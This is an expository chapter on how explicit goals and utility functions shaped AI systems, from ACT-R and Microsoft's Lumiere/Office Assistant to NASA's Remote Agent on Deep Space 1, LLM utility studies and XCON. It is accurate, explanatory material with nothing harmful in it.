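| Disks | Fewest moves (stack model) | Altmann and Trafton's prediction | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

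The predictions are within 10% of the results, and the model correctly predicts that errors rise steeply with a fifth disk. However, the results are only two averages, and they come from the same experiment as the times. The model also assumes that people use the disks as reminders, so that uncovering disk 3 brings back the goal for it. Altmann and Trafton showed that such reminders are enough to produce the observed behaviour, but left later experiments to test whether people depend on them.

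Hodgetts and Jones tested a different consequence by interrupting people in the middle of a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to make their next move after an interruption, and the delay grew if the interruption was longer or involved a more complex task. Anderson and Douglass's model predicts only the effect of duration, because its goals fade with time but don't compete. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts both effects, because a complex task creates more competing goals. Earlier studies had given mixed results; in one, an interruption of 2.75 minutes disrupted a computer-based shopping task no more than one of 30 seconds.

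### Predicting a model's next step

A person could read the current goal directly from either a goal stack or a goal buffer, but only the stack also showed the order in which the program would return to its other goals. With a buffer, an earlier goal such as "finish the letter" may still be in memory, but to predict whether the model will return to it, a person would have to calculate its activation and that of competing memories, and know which reminders the model will encounter.

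The current goal doesn't settle the next action either. When several rules apply, Anderson and colleagues have ACT-R choose by a noisy score,

U = P × G − C,

where P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost, usually in time. Suppose the goal is worth 20. A careful method that succeeds 90% of the time and costs 5 scores 13, and a quick one that succeeds 70% of the time and costs 2 scores 12. With the usual amount of noise, the model picks the careful method about 88% of the time. If the goal is worth only 10, the scores are 4 and 5, and the model picks the quick method 88% of the time, although the goal in the buffer has exactly the same wording.

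## Lumiere and the Office Assistant, where the goal was a utility function

In ACT-R, the choice between a careful method and a quick one depended on a probability, a value and a cost as well as on the wording of the goal. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, puts the whole goal into a utility function. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

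EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o).

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a parcel upstairs by lift or by ramp. Arriving by lift is worth 10, arriving later by ramp is worth 8, and getting stuck in the lift is worth 0. If the lift sticks one time in ten, taking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes the lift. If it sticks three times in ten, the expected utility drops to 7, so the robot takes the ramp. The utilities are the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the utility function can't tell which route the robot will take.

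### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The usual argument for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes four things about them:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
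- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble between B and that third thing.

An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The proof also shows how to find the utilities. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7.

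The theorem doesn't show that people's preferences meet its conditions, and experiments have found many that don't. An agent that meets them need not have a utility function stored anywhere, because the theorem shows only that it chooses as if it had one. The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent wants, so someone who consistently preferred to lose their files would have a utility function too.

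### Guessing what a spreadsheet user needs

Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research began the Lumiere project in 1993 to help people struggling with office software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues 2013, first presented in 1998) sets out the project's aim in an influence diagram, a drawing of a decision with one kind of node for uncertain facts, another for the choice and a third for the utility. Arrows between uncertain facts show which ones affect the probabilities of others. An arrow into the choice shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and arrows into the utility show what the utility depends on. With probabilities and utilities filled in, a program can calculate the best choice for any set of observations.

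In Lumiere's diagram, a person's goals and skill with the software influence what help they need. That need influences what they do with the mouse and keyboard and which words they type into a help query. The program's own goal was to choose the assistance that would maximise the user's expected utility, so it first had to estimate the user's goals.

To find out whether this was feasible, the team first had experts try it. People worked on Excel spreadsheets while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain, and poor advice misled users, who took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever feature it mentioned. The expert then saw them using that feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more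 advice based on it.

The studies also showed which behaviour was informative, such as searching through several menus, undoing an action, or pausing after a burst of activity. The team built these clues into Bayesian networks, the part of an influence diagram that deals with uncertain facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of users want help at a given moment, and that a pause is four times as likely if they do. A pause then raises the odds of wanting help from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5. If the user then searches several menus, which is also four times as likely when they want help, the odds rise to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent given whether the user wants help. Lumiere's network also allowed for an unrelated distraction, which would explain a pause equally well.

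Older observations counted for less. Experts specified how long each observation kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then faded, for instance by setting a half-life measured in further actions by the user.

### When help is worth an interruption

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives the mathematics for deciding when to step in. It comes from LookOut, a later program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. There are four possible outcomes, to which an owner might give these utilities:

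| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Program offers help | 1 | 0.2 |
| Program stays silent | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants help, then

EU(offer) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2,

EU(silence) = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1.

After the pause, when p is 0.5, offering help scores 0.6 and silence 0.7, so the program waits. After the menu search, when p is 0.8, the scores are 0.84 and 0.52, and it offers help. The two are equal at the threshold

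p* = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57,

where 0.8 is what the user loses by an unwanted offer (1 − 0.2) and 0.6 is what they gain from a wanted one (1 − 0.4).

If the owner decides that interruptions are much worse and lowers the value of unwanted help to −0.5, the loss becomes 1.5 and the threshold rises to 1.5 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 0.71. (Horvitz keeps utilities between 0 and 1, but shifting and stretching all four numbers to fit that range wouldn't change the threshold.) The program now stays silent at probabilities between 0.57 and 0.71, where it would have spoken before. Edits like this often went wrong with goal conditions, but this one has the intended effect, provided the program calculates its threshold from these numbers.

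LookOut could also ask users whether they wanted to schedule something. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 if they do and 0.7 if they don't. With the original four utilities, asking is the best choice when the probability that they do is between about 0.43 and 0.71. Below that range the program does nothing, and above it the program goes ahead without asking. Horvitz adds that the utilities depend on circumstances. An unwanted offer is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

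The Lumiere prototype for Excel was simpler. It inferred the probability that the user wanted help and compared it with a threshold that the user had set. *Lumiere Project* describes the control as a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which appeared with every piece of unrequested advice. The team only experimented with calculating the threshold from the harms and benefits of offering help. A slider is easier to use than a table of utilities, but it gives less information. A setting of 0.57 means that an unwanted offer harms the user about 4/3 as much as a wanted one helps them, without showing whether the user cares a great deal about both or hardly at all.

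### What shipped in Office 97

In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that was by default a paperclip, soon known as Clippy. It was a derivative of Lumiere, and Horvitz and colleagues list what had changed:

| | Prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | about 40 problems | up to thousands of user goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of events over time | a few simple actions, most recent only |
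| Typed queries | combined with the user's actions | analysed separately from the actions |
| User's skill | stored profile, updated over time | not considered |
| Inferred need for help | could trigger an offer | used only when the user asked |

The Assistant therefore kept the Bayesian guess about which help topic was relevant but dropped the decision about whether to interrupt. It still interrupted people because, according to Horvitz, the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules that brought the character forward with tips. When he heard of the plan, he worried that it would distract users. The Economist (2000) reported that these non-Bayesian rules added to many users' annoyance.

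The most notorious rule responded to the start of a letter. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in his Hardcore Software memoir, *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, that when a user typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the Assistant displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Accepting its offer of help opened a complicated series of forms whose options mostly went unused.

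Suppose that one in five people who type "Dear" want help with a letter. Offering help then has an expected utility of 0.36 and staying silent 0.88, using the utilities in the table above, so a program that followed them would have stayed quiet. The size of the gap between Lumiere's stated aim and the Assistant's behaviour is unknown, because Horvitz and colleagues document what Microsoft left out but do not count the resulting unwanted interruptions. But anyone who expected from the influence diagram that the shipped program would weigh the drawbacks of interrupting would have been wrong about every tip it volunteered.

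It is less clear whether the missing part would have saved the Assistant. Sinofsky considers the letter rule the main mistake, but he also thinks the AI of the time was inadequate, because Office had too many commands for a program to guess reliably what a user was doing. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work told The Economist that Office hadn't used enough of it. Neither account reports a trial of the two designs on the same users. On 11 April 2001, Microsoft stopped turning the Assistant on by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

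### Other ways for numbers and behaviour to part

The Assistant departed from its designers' utilities because it lacked the part that would have used them. Even a program that contains the whole calculation can do something that a reader of its utility function wouldn't expect.

One cause is that people contradict themselves when asked for their utilities. A user might accept the four numbers in the table, which imply a threshold of 0.57, and then move the slider to 0.9. With the other three values fixed, 0.9 implies that unwanted help is worth −4.4, not 0.2. Whether the program uses the table or the slider, it will contradict something the user told it. Such inconsistencies have causes besides carelessness. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but set a higher selling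 price on the second.

The probabilities can also be wrong, even when the utilities are right. If the program estimates a 0.7 probability that a user wants help in situations where only 40% of users do, it will offer help, because 0.7 is above the threshold. The offer has an average utility of 0.52, while silence would have had 0.76. When Lumiere's experts guessed wrong, their bad advice changed what users did, which seemed to confirm the guess. A program that learned from such reactions could become more confident in its mistakes.

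The program's choice also depends on how far ahead it searches. Suppose one action brings 3 points now and nothing later, and another brings 1 point now and 5 later. The totals are 3 and 6, so the second has the higher utility. A program that looks only one step ahead compares 3 with 1 and takes the first. The owner could raise the later reward from 5 to 500 without changing the choice, because the program doesn't search far enough to reach it.

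Looking further ahead would fix this example, but every program has to stop somewhere. In the late 1980s and early 1990s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision in its own right. On their account a computation is an action, whose benefit is the expected improvement in what the program does afterwards and whose cost is the time it takes. The program should carry on thinking only while

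expected gain from a better choice − cost of the time > 0.

In the example, a second step of search would gain 3 points, but the program can't compute this in advance. Suppose we estimate from experience that searching further has a 40% chance of changing the program's choice, with an average gain of 3 points when it does. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. If the delay loses 0.5 points, the program should search further. If it loses 2, the program should act at once, even though it will sometimes miss the 6. The same trade-off applied to the robot in Tileworld, which also scored its options.

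Deciding whether to think also takes time, and applying the rule to each such decision would never end. Russell and Wefald instead used quick estimates, for example by treating each computation as if it were the last before acting. Horvitz's group had a similar idea for Lumiere, where a quick analysis could decide whether to run a larger one. A program can therefore reasonably fail to maximize its own utility function. To predict its behavior, a person also needs its estimates of the value of thinking and the utility lost to delay, neither of which appears in the utilities of the outcomes.

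### A utility function for any behaviour

We can't work out a system's utilities just by watching what it does, because any behaviour fits some utility function. One such function for the Office Assistant assigns 1 to every course of events in which the paperclip appears after somebody types "Dear", and 0 to every other. The Assistant maximises this function perfectly, although it has only a rule.

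Restricting the function to the four outcomes in the table makes it more informative, but it can still mislead. If one in five letter writers want help and the other three utilities stay the same, interrupting them is the best choice only if unwanted help has a utility of at least 0.85. An observer could incorrectly explain this behaviour by concluding that the Assistant's designers thought interruptions were nearly harmless, or by keeping the value of 0.2 and concluding that the program believed most letter writers wanted help.

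Changing a stated utility function can test whether it controls a system's behavior. LookOut let users enter their own utilities and calculated new thresholds from them. If a user lowers the value of unwanted help from 0.2 to −0.5, LookOut should stop offering help at probabilities between 0.57 and 0.71 but continue offering it at 0.8.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models are not built with a utility function, but researchers have recently fitted such functions to their choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, argues that as models become more capable, their choices fit increasingly coherent utility functions, and that the models have values their developers did not explicitly program. It proposes studying and adjusting those values directly, because correcting outward behaviour may not be enough.

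The basic method is to ask a model many times which of two outcomes it prefers, fit a utility to each outcome, and check whether the utilities predict choices left out of the fitting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, compared with about half for guessing. Across the 28 combinations of model and topic, the scores ranged from 88.9% to 100%.

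These results are much stronger than a fit made after the fact, since the functions could have failed on the new choices. They show that the models answer this kind of question consistently. But a ranking is enough to predict a model's choice between two outcomes, and the same study also tested whether the rankings affected what the models did. As its title indicates, it found that the preferences failed to work as incentives. If a model says it prefers one outcome but doesn't respond when its actions would bring that outcome about, the fitted number describes its answers and is a poor guide to its actions.

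In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that models have coherent values. They used the same sort of forced choice but systematically varied its details. Such a test might offer a model a growing sum of money against a fixed alternative. A model with coherent values should switch to the money once and stay there, whereas an incoherent one might switch back and forth. They found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, and no sign that greater capability produced coherence, which contradicts the trend in *Utility Engineering*. Models that had time to reason before answering were less incoherent. Both results can hold for the questions each group asked, since a model may rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond erratically to small changes in them. But a utility function that works only for one list is much less useful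 for predicting what a model will do in new situations.

Some developers now use language models to estimate a person's utilities, as Lumiere's experts did by hand. A program might ask the model how much the person would pay for a particular flight, fit a utility function to the answers, and choose on the person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such estimates for flights, apartments and hotels with six models. They found large and persistent inconsistencies, so no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. If a program like LookOut asked a model how much its user minded interruptions, and got 0.2 from one question and −0.5 from another, its threshold would be 0.57 or 0.71 depending on which question its programmer used.

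## NASA's Remote Agent, where operators sent goals to a spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a spacecraft about 120 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal took nearly seven minutes each way. Remote Agent was the same general kind of program as Shakey's planner and execution monitor, which had controlled a cart in rooms its builders had prepared. NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed Remote Agent together. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 the previous October to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine.

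Spacecraft operators normally write long lists of timed commands and check them against the craft's operating rules. With Remote Agent, they could send goals instead. JPL's public example was "Find your position, and fire your ion engine whenever practical." The goals used in flight were more exact. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two: spend an hour a day working out the craft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

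### From two goals to a timed plan

Remote Agent kept its goals in a mission profile, a file that operators could edit from the ground and that could in principle cover a whole mission. A mission manager selected the goals for the next few days and passed them to the planner.

To work out its orbit, the craft had to photograph asteroids whose positions were known. The planner asked the navigation software which ones to use, and then applied its rules about the spacecraft:

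- The camera must be on, and pointing at the asteroid, while it takes the pictures.
- If the craft is pointing elsewhere, it must turn first.
- The camera may not take pictures while the engine is thrusting.
- The engine must be on standby immediately before and after it thrusts. While thrusting, it needs 2,416 watts, and the craft must keep pointing in one direction.

STRIPS assumed that actions took no time. In Remote Agent's plans, every action and state, such as "pointing at the asteroid", occupied an interval of time. Each plan gave ranges for the start and end times so a short delay would not ruin it. The plans in the experiment had 15 to 25 activities each, and the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one on the spacecraft's slow processor.

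The executive then carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands. In the executive, a goal was a state to maintain for a certain time, such as keeping a device on from 2:00 until 3:00. If the device went off at 2:30, the executive would try to turn it on again. These goals resemble the (# p) goals of PRS.

### How Livingstone inferred a fault

The executive relied on a third program, Livingstone, to identify the spacecraft's state. Livingstone had a model in which each component could be in one of several modes. A power switch's modes included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. After every command, Livingstone used the model to predict the sensor readings. If the real readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted them.

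Suppose the executive sends a command to turn a switch off. One sensor reports the switch's position, another measures the current through it, and each of the three parts fails independently one time in a thousand. If the position sensor reads "on" but the current sensor detects no current, Livingstone would diagnose a broken position sensor, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The alternative, a stuck switch and a broken current sensor, has a probability of about 1 in a million. If the position sensor reads "on" and the current sensor detects current, a stuck switch is the likelier explanation, because otherwise both sensors must have failed.

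Livingstone needed only a description of how the parts behaved and how they were connected, whereas MYCIN needed rules from specialists. Each component also had an "unknown" mode that was consistent with any reading, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed in a way nobody had foreseen. It used the same model to suggest repairs, by searching for the lowest-cost state that would meet the executive's request.

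### The camera that would not switch off

The experimenters could not count on a real fault turning up in two days, so they simulated some by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In one of these tests the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck:

1. The plan had the camera switched off after the navigation pictures, and the executive issued the command.
2. Livingstone expected readings that matched a camera that was off. The false readings showed that it was still on.
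3. Livingstone reported this, and the executive asked it for a repair. The simplest was to try the switch again.
4. When repeated attempts had failed, Livingstone concluded that the switch was permanently stuck.
5. The executive could no longer carry out the plan. It discarded what was left, put the craft into a safe standby state, and told the planner what had happened.
6. The planner made a new plan for the remaining goals, with the camera on throughout. The executive left standby and started on it.

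When something went wrong, Remote Agent first tried to repair the fault and keep its plan, and it made a new plan only if the repair failed. PLANEX on Shakey also avoided replanning where it could, but it did not work out why a condition had failed.

The simulated fault also helped keep the camera on. Two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 had decided that they did not want the camera switched off, because that might affect its temperature. The team therefore left the fault in place for the whole run. Neither of the two goals mentioned the camera, so someone who read only the goals could not have predicted whether it would be on or off.

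### Two days in May

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. A simple graph on the ground showed how far the planner had got and how often it had to go back and try something else. The team was first surprised soon after the start, when the planner went back much more often than in a test the day before, although the conditions were supposed to be the same.

The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the file of asteroids to photograph was different on the spacecraft and on the ground computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, takes this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. That is fair, but it was also luck, since nobody had meant to change them. Anyone reading the ground copy would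 have seen goals that the spacecraft did not have. Bernard and colleagues admit that the unexpected search made them uneasy, much as critics of autonomy had said operators would be.

The simulated camera fault, the new plan and the turns towards the asteroids all went well, and the ion engine started. But at about 7 on Tuesday morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. Data from the craft showed that the program was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The team used low-level commands to get more information from the executive, then ended the run. They estimated that it had met 70% of its objectives.

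By late afternoon the team had found the error in the executive's code and written a correction. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a new six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. The project's managers accepted the new run but refused to send up the correction because there had been too little time to test it. The error had never occurred on the ground and was unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did.

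The second run took place on Friday, with three more simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, recognised that a bad reading came from a faulty sensor, and switched to another way of steering when a thruster valve appeared to be stuck. A real problem also occurred when a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before reaching Remote Agent, which from then on had a false belief about the engine. Bernard and colleagues write that the team knew the program was vulnerable to this and that sending the readings repeatedly would have avoided it. The mistake did no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives.

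The developers therefore claim success on 100% of their objectives, over 29 hours of operation and then another six. Most of these objectives were to demonstrate capabilities, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure. The flight demonstrations are good evidence that the design could work, but they are not much evidence of how long it would have kept working.

### A signal that arrived too early

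The executive ran several threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor or run at the same time. Two of them had to wait for each other's signals. To avoid missing a signal that came while it was busy, a thread kept a note of how many it had already dealt with, and compared this with a counter before it went to sleep. Here is how that went wrong, with invented numbers:

| Step | Signals thread A has dealt with | Counter |
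|---|---|---|
| A compares the two numbers, finds no new signal and decides to sleep | 7 | 7 |
| Before A is asleep, thread B sends a signal. No thread is waiting for it, so it wakes nothing | 7 | 8 |
| A goes to sleep and waits for the next signal | 7 | 8 |
| B waits for a signal from A, which A sends only after waking up | 7 | 8 |

Both threads now wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. The error is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which thread acts first. The remedy is to put the comparison and the step that puts A to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. B's signal would then come either before the comparison, where A would detect it, or after A was asleep, when it would wake A.

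The mission profile still limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust, and the plan still contained the step that would shut the engine down. Both were correct and readable, but neither could have any effect while the executive was stuck. The goals described what the spacecraft should do but did not cover the software threads that had to carry it out. Livingstone could not help, because its model covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, but not the executive's code.

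The readable plan helped people notice the fault because it showed when the engine should have stopped. From the telemetry, they could also rule out that Remote Agent had abandoned the plan or that a single command had been lost. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the program with diagnosing its own problem, but in the developers' technical account, people made the diagnosis from the data the program sent them.

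### The same error in 1997

Two years before the flight, a group at Ames had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used a model checker, a program that examines every state another program can reach. An ordinary test follows one order of events, but two threads of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 orders, and the error may occur in only a few of them.

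Remote Agent was written in Lisp, which was too complicated for the model checker, so Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of it by hand to a 500-line model, which took 12 weeks of work. Each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, one of them in a routine that checked for conflicts between what the tasks required and the actual state of the spacecraft. If something changed when the routine was already about to sleep, the routine missed the change. They suggested fixing this with a critical section.

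The researchers in the 1997 study wanted to try out the method, so they never checked the rest of the executive. The code that failed in flight was written after the study, and it again lacked the critical section.

After the deadlock, the same group set out to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them and ran the checker. They found the deadlock by Sunday. The result is somewhat less impressive because they already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. But it shows that the method could have caught the error before launch if anyone had applied it to that code.

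Ron Garret, who led the work on the executive, explains in CoRecursive's *LISP in Space* how the error got in. He had designed a special language for the executive that was supposed to make deadlocks impossible. A programmer who worked for him could not do what he needed in that language, so he used a more basic Lisp command that bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself for never telling the programmer not to do this. He also says there was a formal proof that the code was safe, but it held only if programmers kept to the special language. The study by Havelund and colleagues was more limited than this proof, because it covered part of the code and relied on simplifications that nobody had proved correct.

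### Testing a planner on plans nobody has seen

The deadlock went undetected in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's copy of the flight system. JPL says the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. The planner, by contrast, gave a great deal of trouble on the ground but worked well in flight.

Remote Agent could make too many plans to test them all, so the team started with the planned flight and varied the goals, the initial state and the times of faults. Nayak and colleagues mention about 200 variations for the planner. The team chose these variations so that every pair of values occurred together in at least one test, which required far fewer tests than trying every combination.

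In early 1999 problems appeared that these tests had missed. Usually the planner was working correctly but "thrashing", trying and abandoning options until its time ran out. One case depended on the combination of how long the engine took to start, how soon the next pictures were due, and how long the craft needed to turn, so tests that covered only pairs of quantities could not reliably find it. The testers had also assumed that no turn took more than 20 minutes, when some took over an hour. The managers' new limits had cut the experiment from six days to two, which removed the spare time that had made planning easy.

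With little time left, the team focused its tests on when the planner might have to make a new plan. A fault could occur in any of the 172,800 seconds in two days, but the structure of the plan changed at only 25 points, such as when it became too late to fit in a task. The team identified these points by hand and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two new bugs and calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of the possible times, or about 14 minutes in total. They prepared a procedure for that case and accepted the risk.

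The total number of bugs found in testing is uncertain. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months on the simpler test computers, while Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports in two years, some of which were requests or reminders rather than bugs. Nayak and colleagues say developers often fixed bugs without reporting them, which may explain part of the difference. None of the papers explains its counting method, so these figures can't be used to compare Remote Agent with other software.

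From January 1999, a board reviewed every proposed change to the software and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Each correction would have produced a program that nobody had fully tested, so the board often preferred to leave a bug in and avoid the conditions that triggered it during the flight. The managers refused to send up the correction in May for the same reason.

### One command to switch it off

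Operators on the ground or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely with a single command. The command went to the RAX Manager, a small program in the regular flight software that carried all messages between that software and Remote Agent. The manager cut off the messages at once and then stopped Remote Agent.

Ana's cancellation worked only if her delivery robot processed the message and reconsidered its goal. The RAX Manager, by contrast, could stop Remote Agent's commands from reaching the spacecraft whatever Remote Agent believed or intended, and even if its threads were waiting for each other. Nayak and colleagues say this control was important in persuading the project's managers to allow the experiment.

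Fault protection also served as a backup. The team set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than the ordinary software would. If Remote Agent failed to solve a problem quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and handle the problem.

This left two main dangers, that Remote Agent would use too much of the computer's resources or that it would send a harmful command before anyone stopped it. The team tested the first by deliberately making the agent waste memory, processor time and transmission capacity. For the second, engineers who knew each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from practice runs. Switching off the agent would not undo a command it had already sent, so operators might still have to deal with an engine it had left running.

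### After Deep Space 1

The developers believed that the flight had made NASA more willing to use such software, and Bernard and colleagues list several projects that were evaluating parts of the software. By contrast, Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, calls the experiment a technological success but a "political disaster", and says it was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

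Garret's claim is too strong, although he had inside knowledge and no evident reason to play down his own work. When he made it, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite had been using a program called the Autonomous Sciencecraft for years. The program analysed pictures on board for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and could change the satellite's plan to photograph them again. It remained in use until the satellite retired in 2017. Garret's narrower claim, that no interplanetary craft had since been under fully autonomous control, is easier to defend.

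The flight can't have been the only cause of that either. Remote Agent was originally meant to control the whole mission, but in March 1997, two years before the deadlock, the project reduced it to an experiment of at most six days. Garret also describes four teams with nobody in charge of combining their work, operators whose jobs the software threatened, and his own bluntness towards them. His memory of the details is uncertain, as he says himself. He recalls the spacecraft as 150 million miles away, twice JPL's figure at the time. He also says that the team freed the stuck program and let it continue, but both papers from 1999 and 2000 report that the team stopped it and flew a new run on Friday.

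The software was not easy for operators to use, even though its goals were readable. The team could redirect the spacecraft overnight, which would have been much harder with a list of timed commands, but Bernard and colleagues call writing a mission profile a "black art" that only one or two of them had mastered. Choosing a set of goals for which the planner could find a plan in time required knowing how the planner searched.

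Later missions have given software narrower jobs. The Perseverance rover on Mars has an onboard planner that can reschedule activities when earlier ones run shorter or longer than expected, but people on Earth still choose the activities. In December 2025, a language model took over part of the work on the ground. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude, an Anthropic model that can also interpret images, analysed pictures from orbit and slope data, then produced a route as a series of waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers had done this job for 28 years. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

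Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude wrote the commands. Before sending them, JPL's engineers ran them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Remote Agent's team could not test a plan made in space this way, so they had to test the planner beforehand and trust it to handle whatever situations arose. JPL's engineers also knew where the rover was supposed to go, though not its exact track, because it still compared possible paths as it drove.

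## XCON, Brooks's robots and the turn to learned systems

Each of Remote Agent's two goals fitted in a sentence. Most of the work went into the rules about turning and thrusting, the model of switches and valves, and the tests. Many earlier systems had the same imbalance, which largely explains why explicit goals lost ground from the late 1980s onwards. Few people objected to writing a goal down, but acting on it required a great deal of other written knowledge, planning could take too long, and stored symbols worked badly with cameras and moving surroundings. After 2012, training also gave much better results on some tasks for which nobody had managed to write down the knowledge.

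### Six thousand rules for putting computers together

The best record of how much work written knowledge took comes from Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold its VAX computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Someone had to check that the parts worked together, add any that were missing and draw diagrams of what went where. Several conventional programs had failed at this. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned about labels such as "GOAL") then wrote an expert system called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

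McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how XCON worked. Its memory held the components on the order, the layout so far, and the name of the current subtask, such as putting modules into a box. Each rule added a little to the layout or changed the subtask. For example, if the next module connected terminals and a suitable slot was free, one rule changed the subtask to checking for panel space. Configuring an order typically took about 1,000 steps.

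XCON, one of the best-known commercial successes of symbolic AI, ran largely without declarative goals. The name of a subtask was a procedural goal, since it only called up a group of rules. McDermott had originally given each subtask a rule to test whether its goal had been achieved, but these rules proved unnecessary. XCON could place components in an order that never required it to undo a step, so a subtask was finished when no more rules matched. His team removed about 100 goal-testing rules when they rewrote the program in 1980.

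The rest of the rules kept multiplying:

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | configures simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | ready for a formal test |
| June 1980 | 500 | rewritten in a newer language |
| December 1980 | 850 | handles two VAX models and plans floor layouts |
| 1984 | 2,500 | handles all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules change every year |

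In April 1979 McDermott guessed that XCON had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules. The experts couldn't list everything in advance, and usually noticed a gap only when they saw XCON get an order wrong. For two subtasks they insisted that they had told McDermott everything, so he wrote fixed procedures, which he later had to replace with about 25 rules. AI researchers call this slow transfer of knowledge from experts to a program the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

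Testing didn't remove the gaps either. In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and were extremely impressed, finding 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Yet from May to December 1980, Digital's factories reported problems with about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were errors in XCON itself, and they affected roughly 24% of orders (three-fifths of 40%). This is about the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50, even though the developers had fixed those 12, because new orders kept exposing new gaps.

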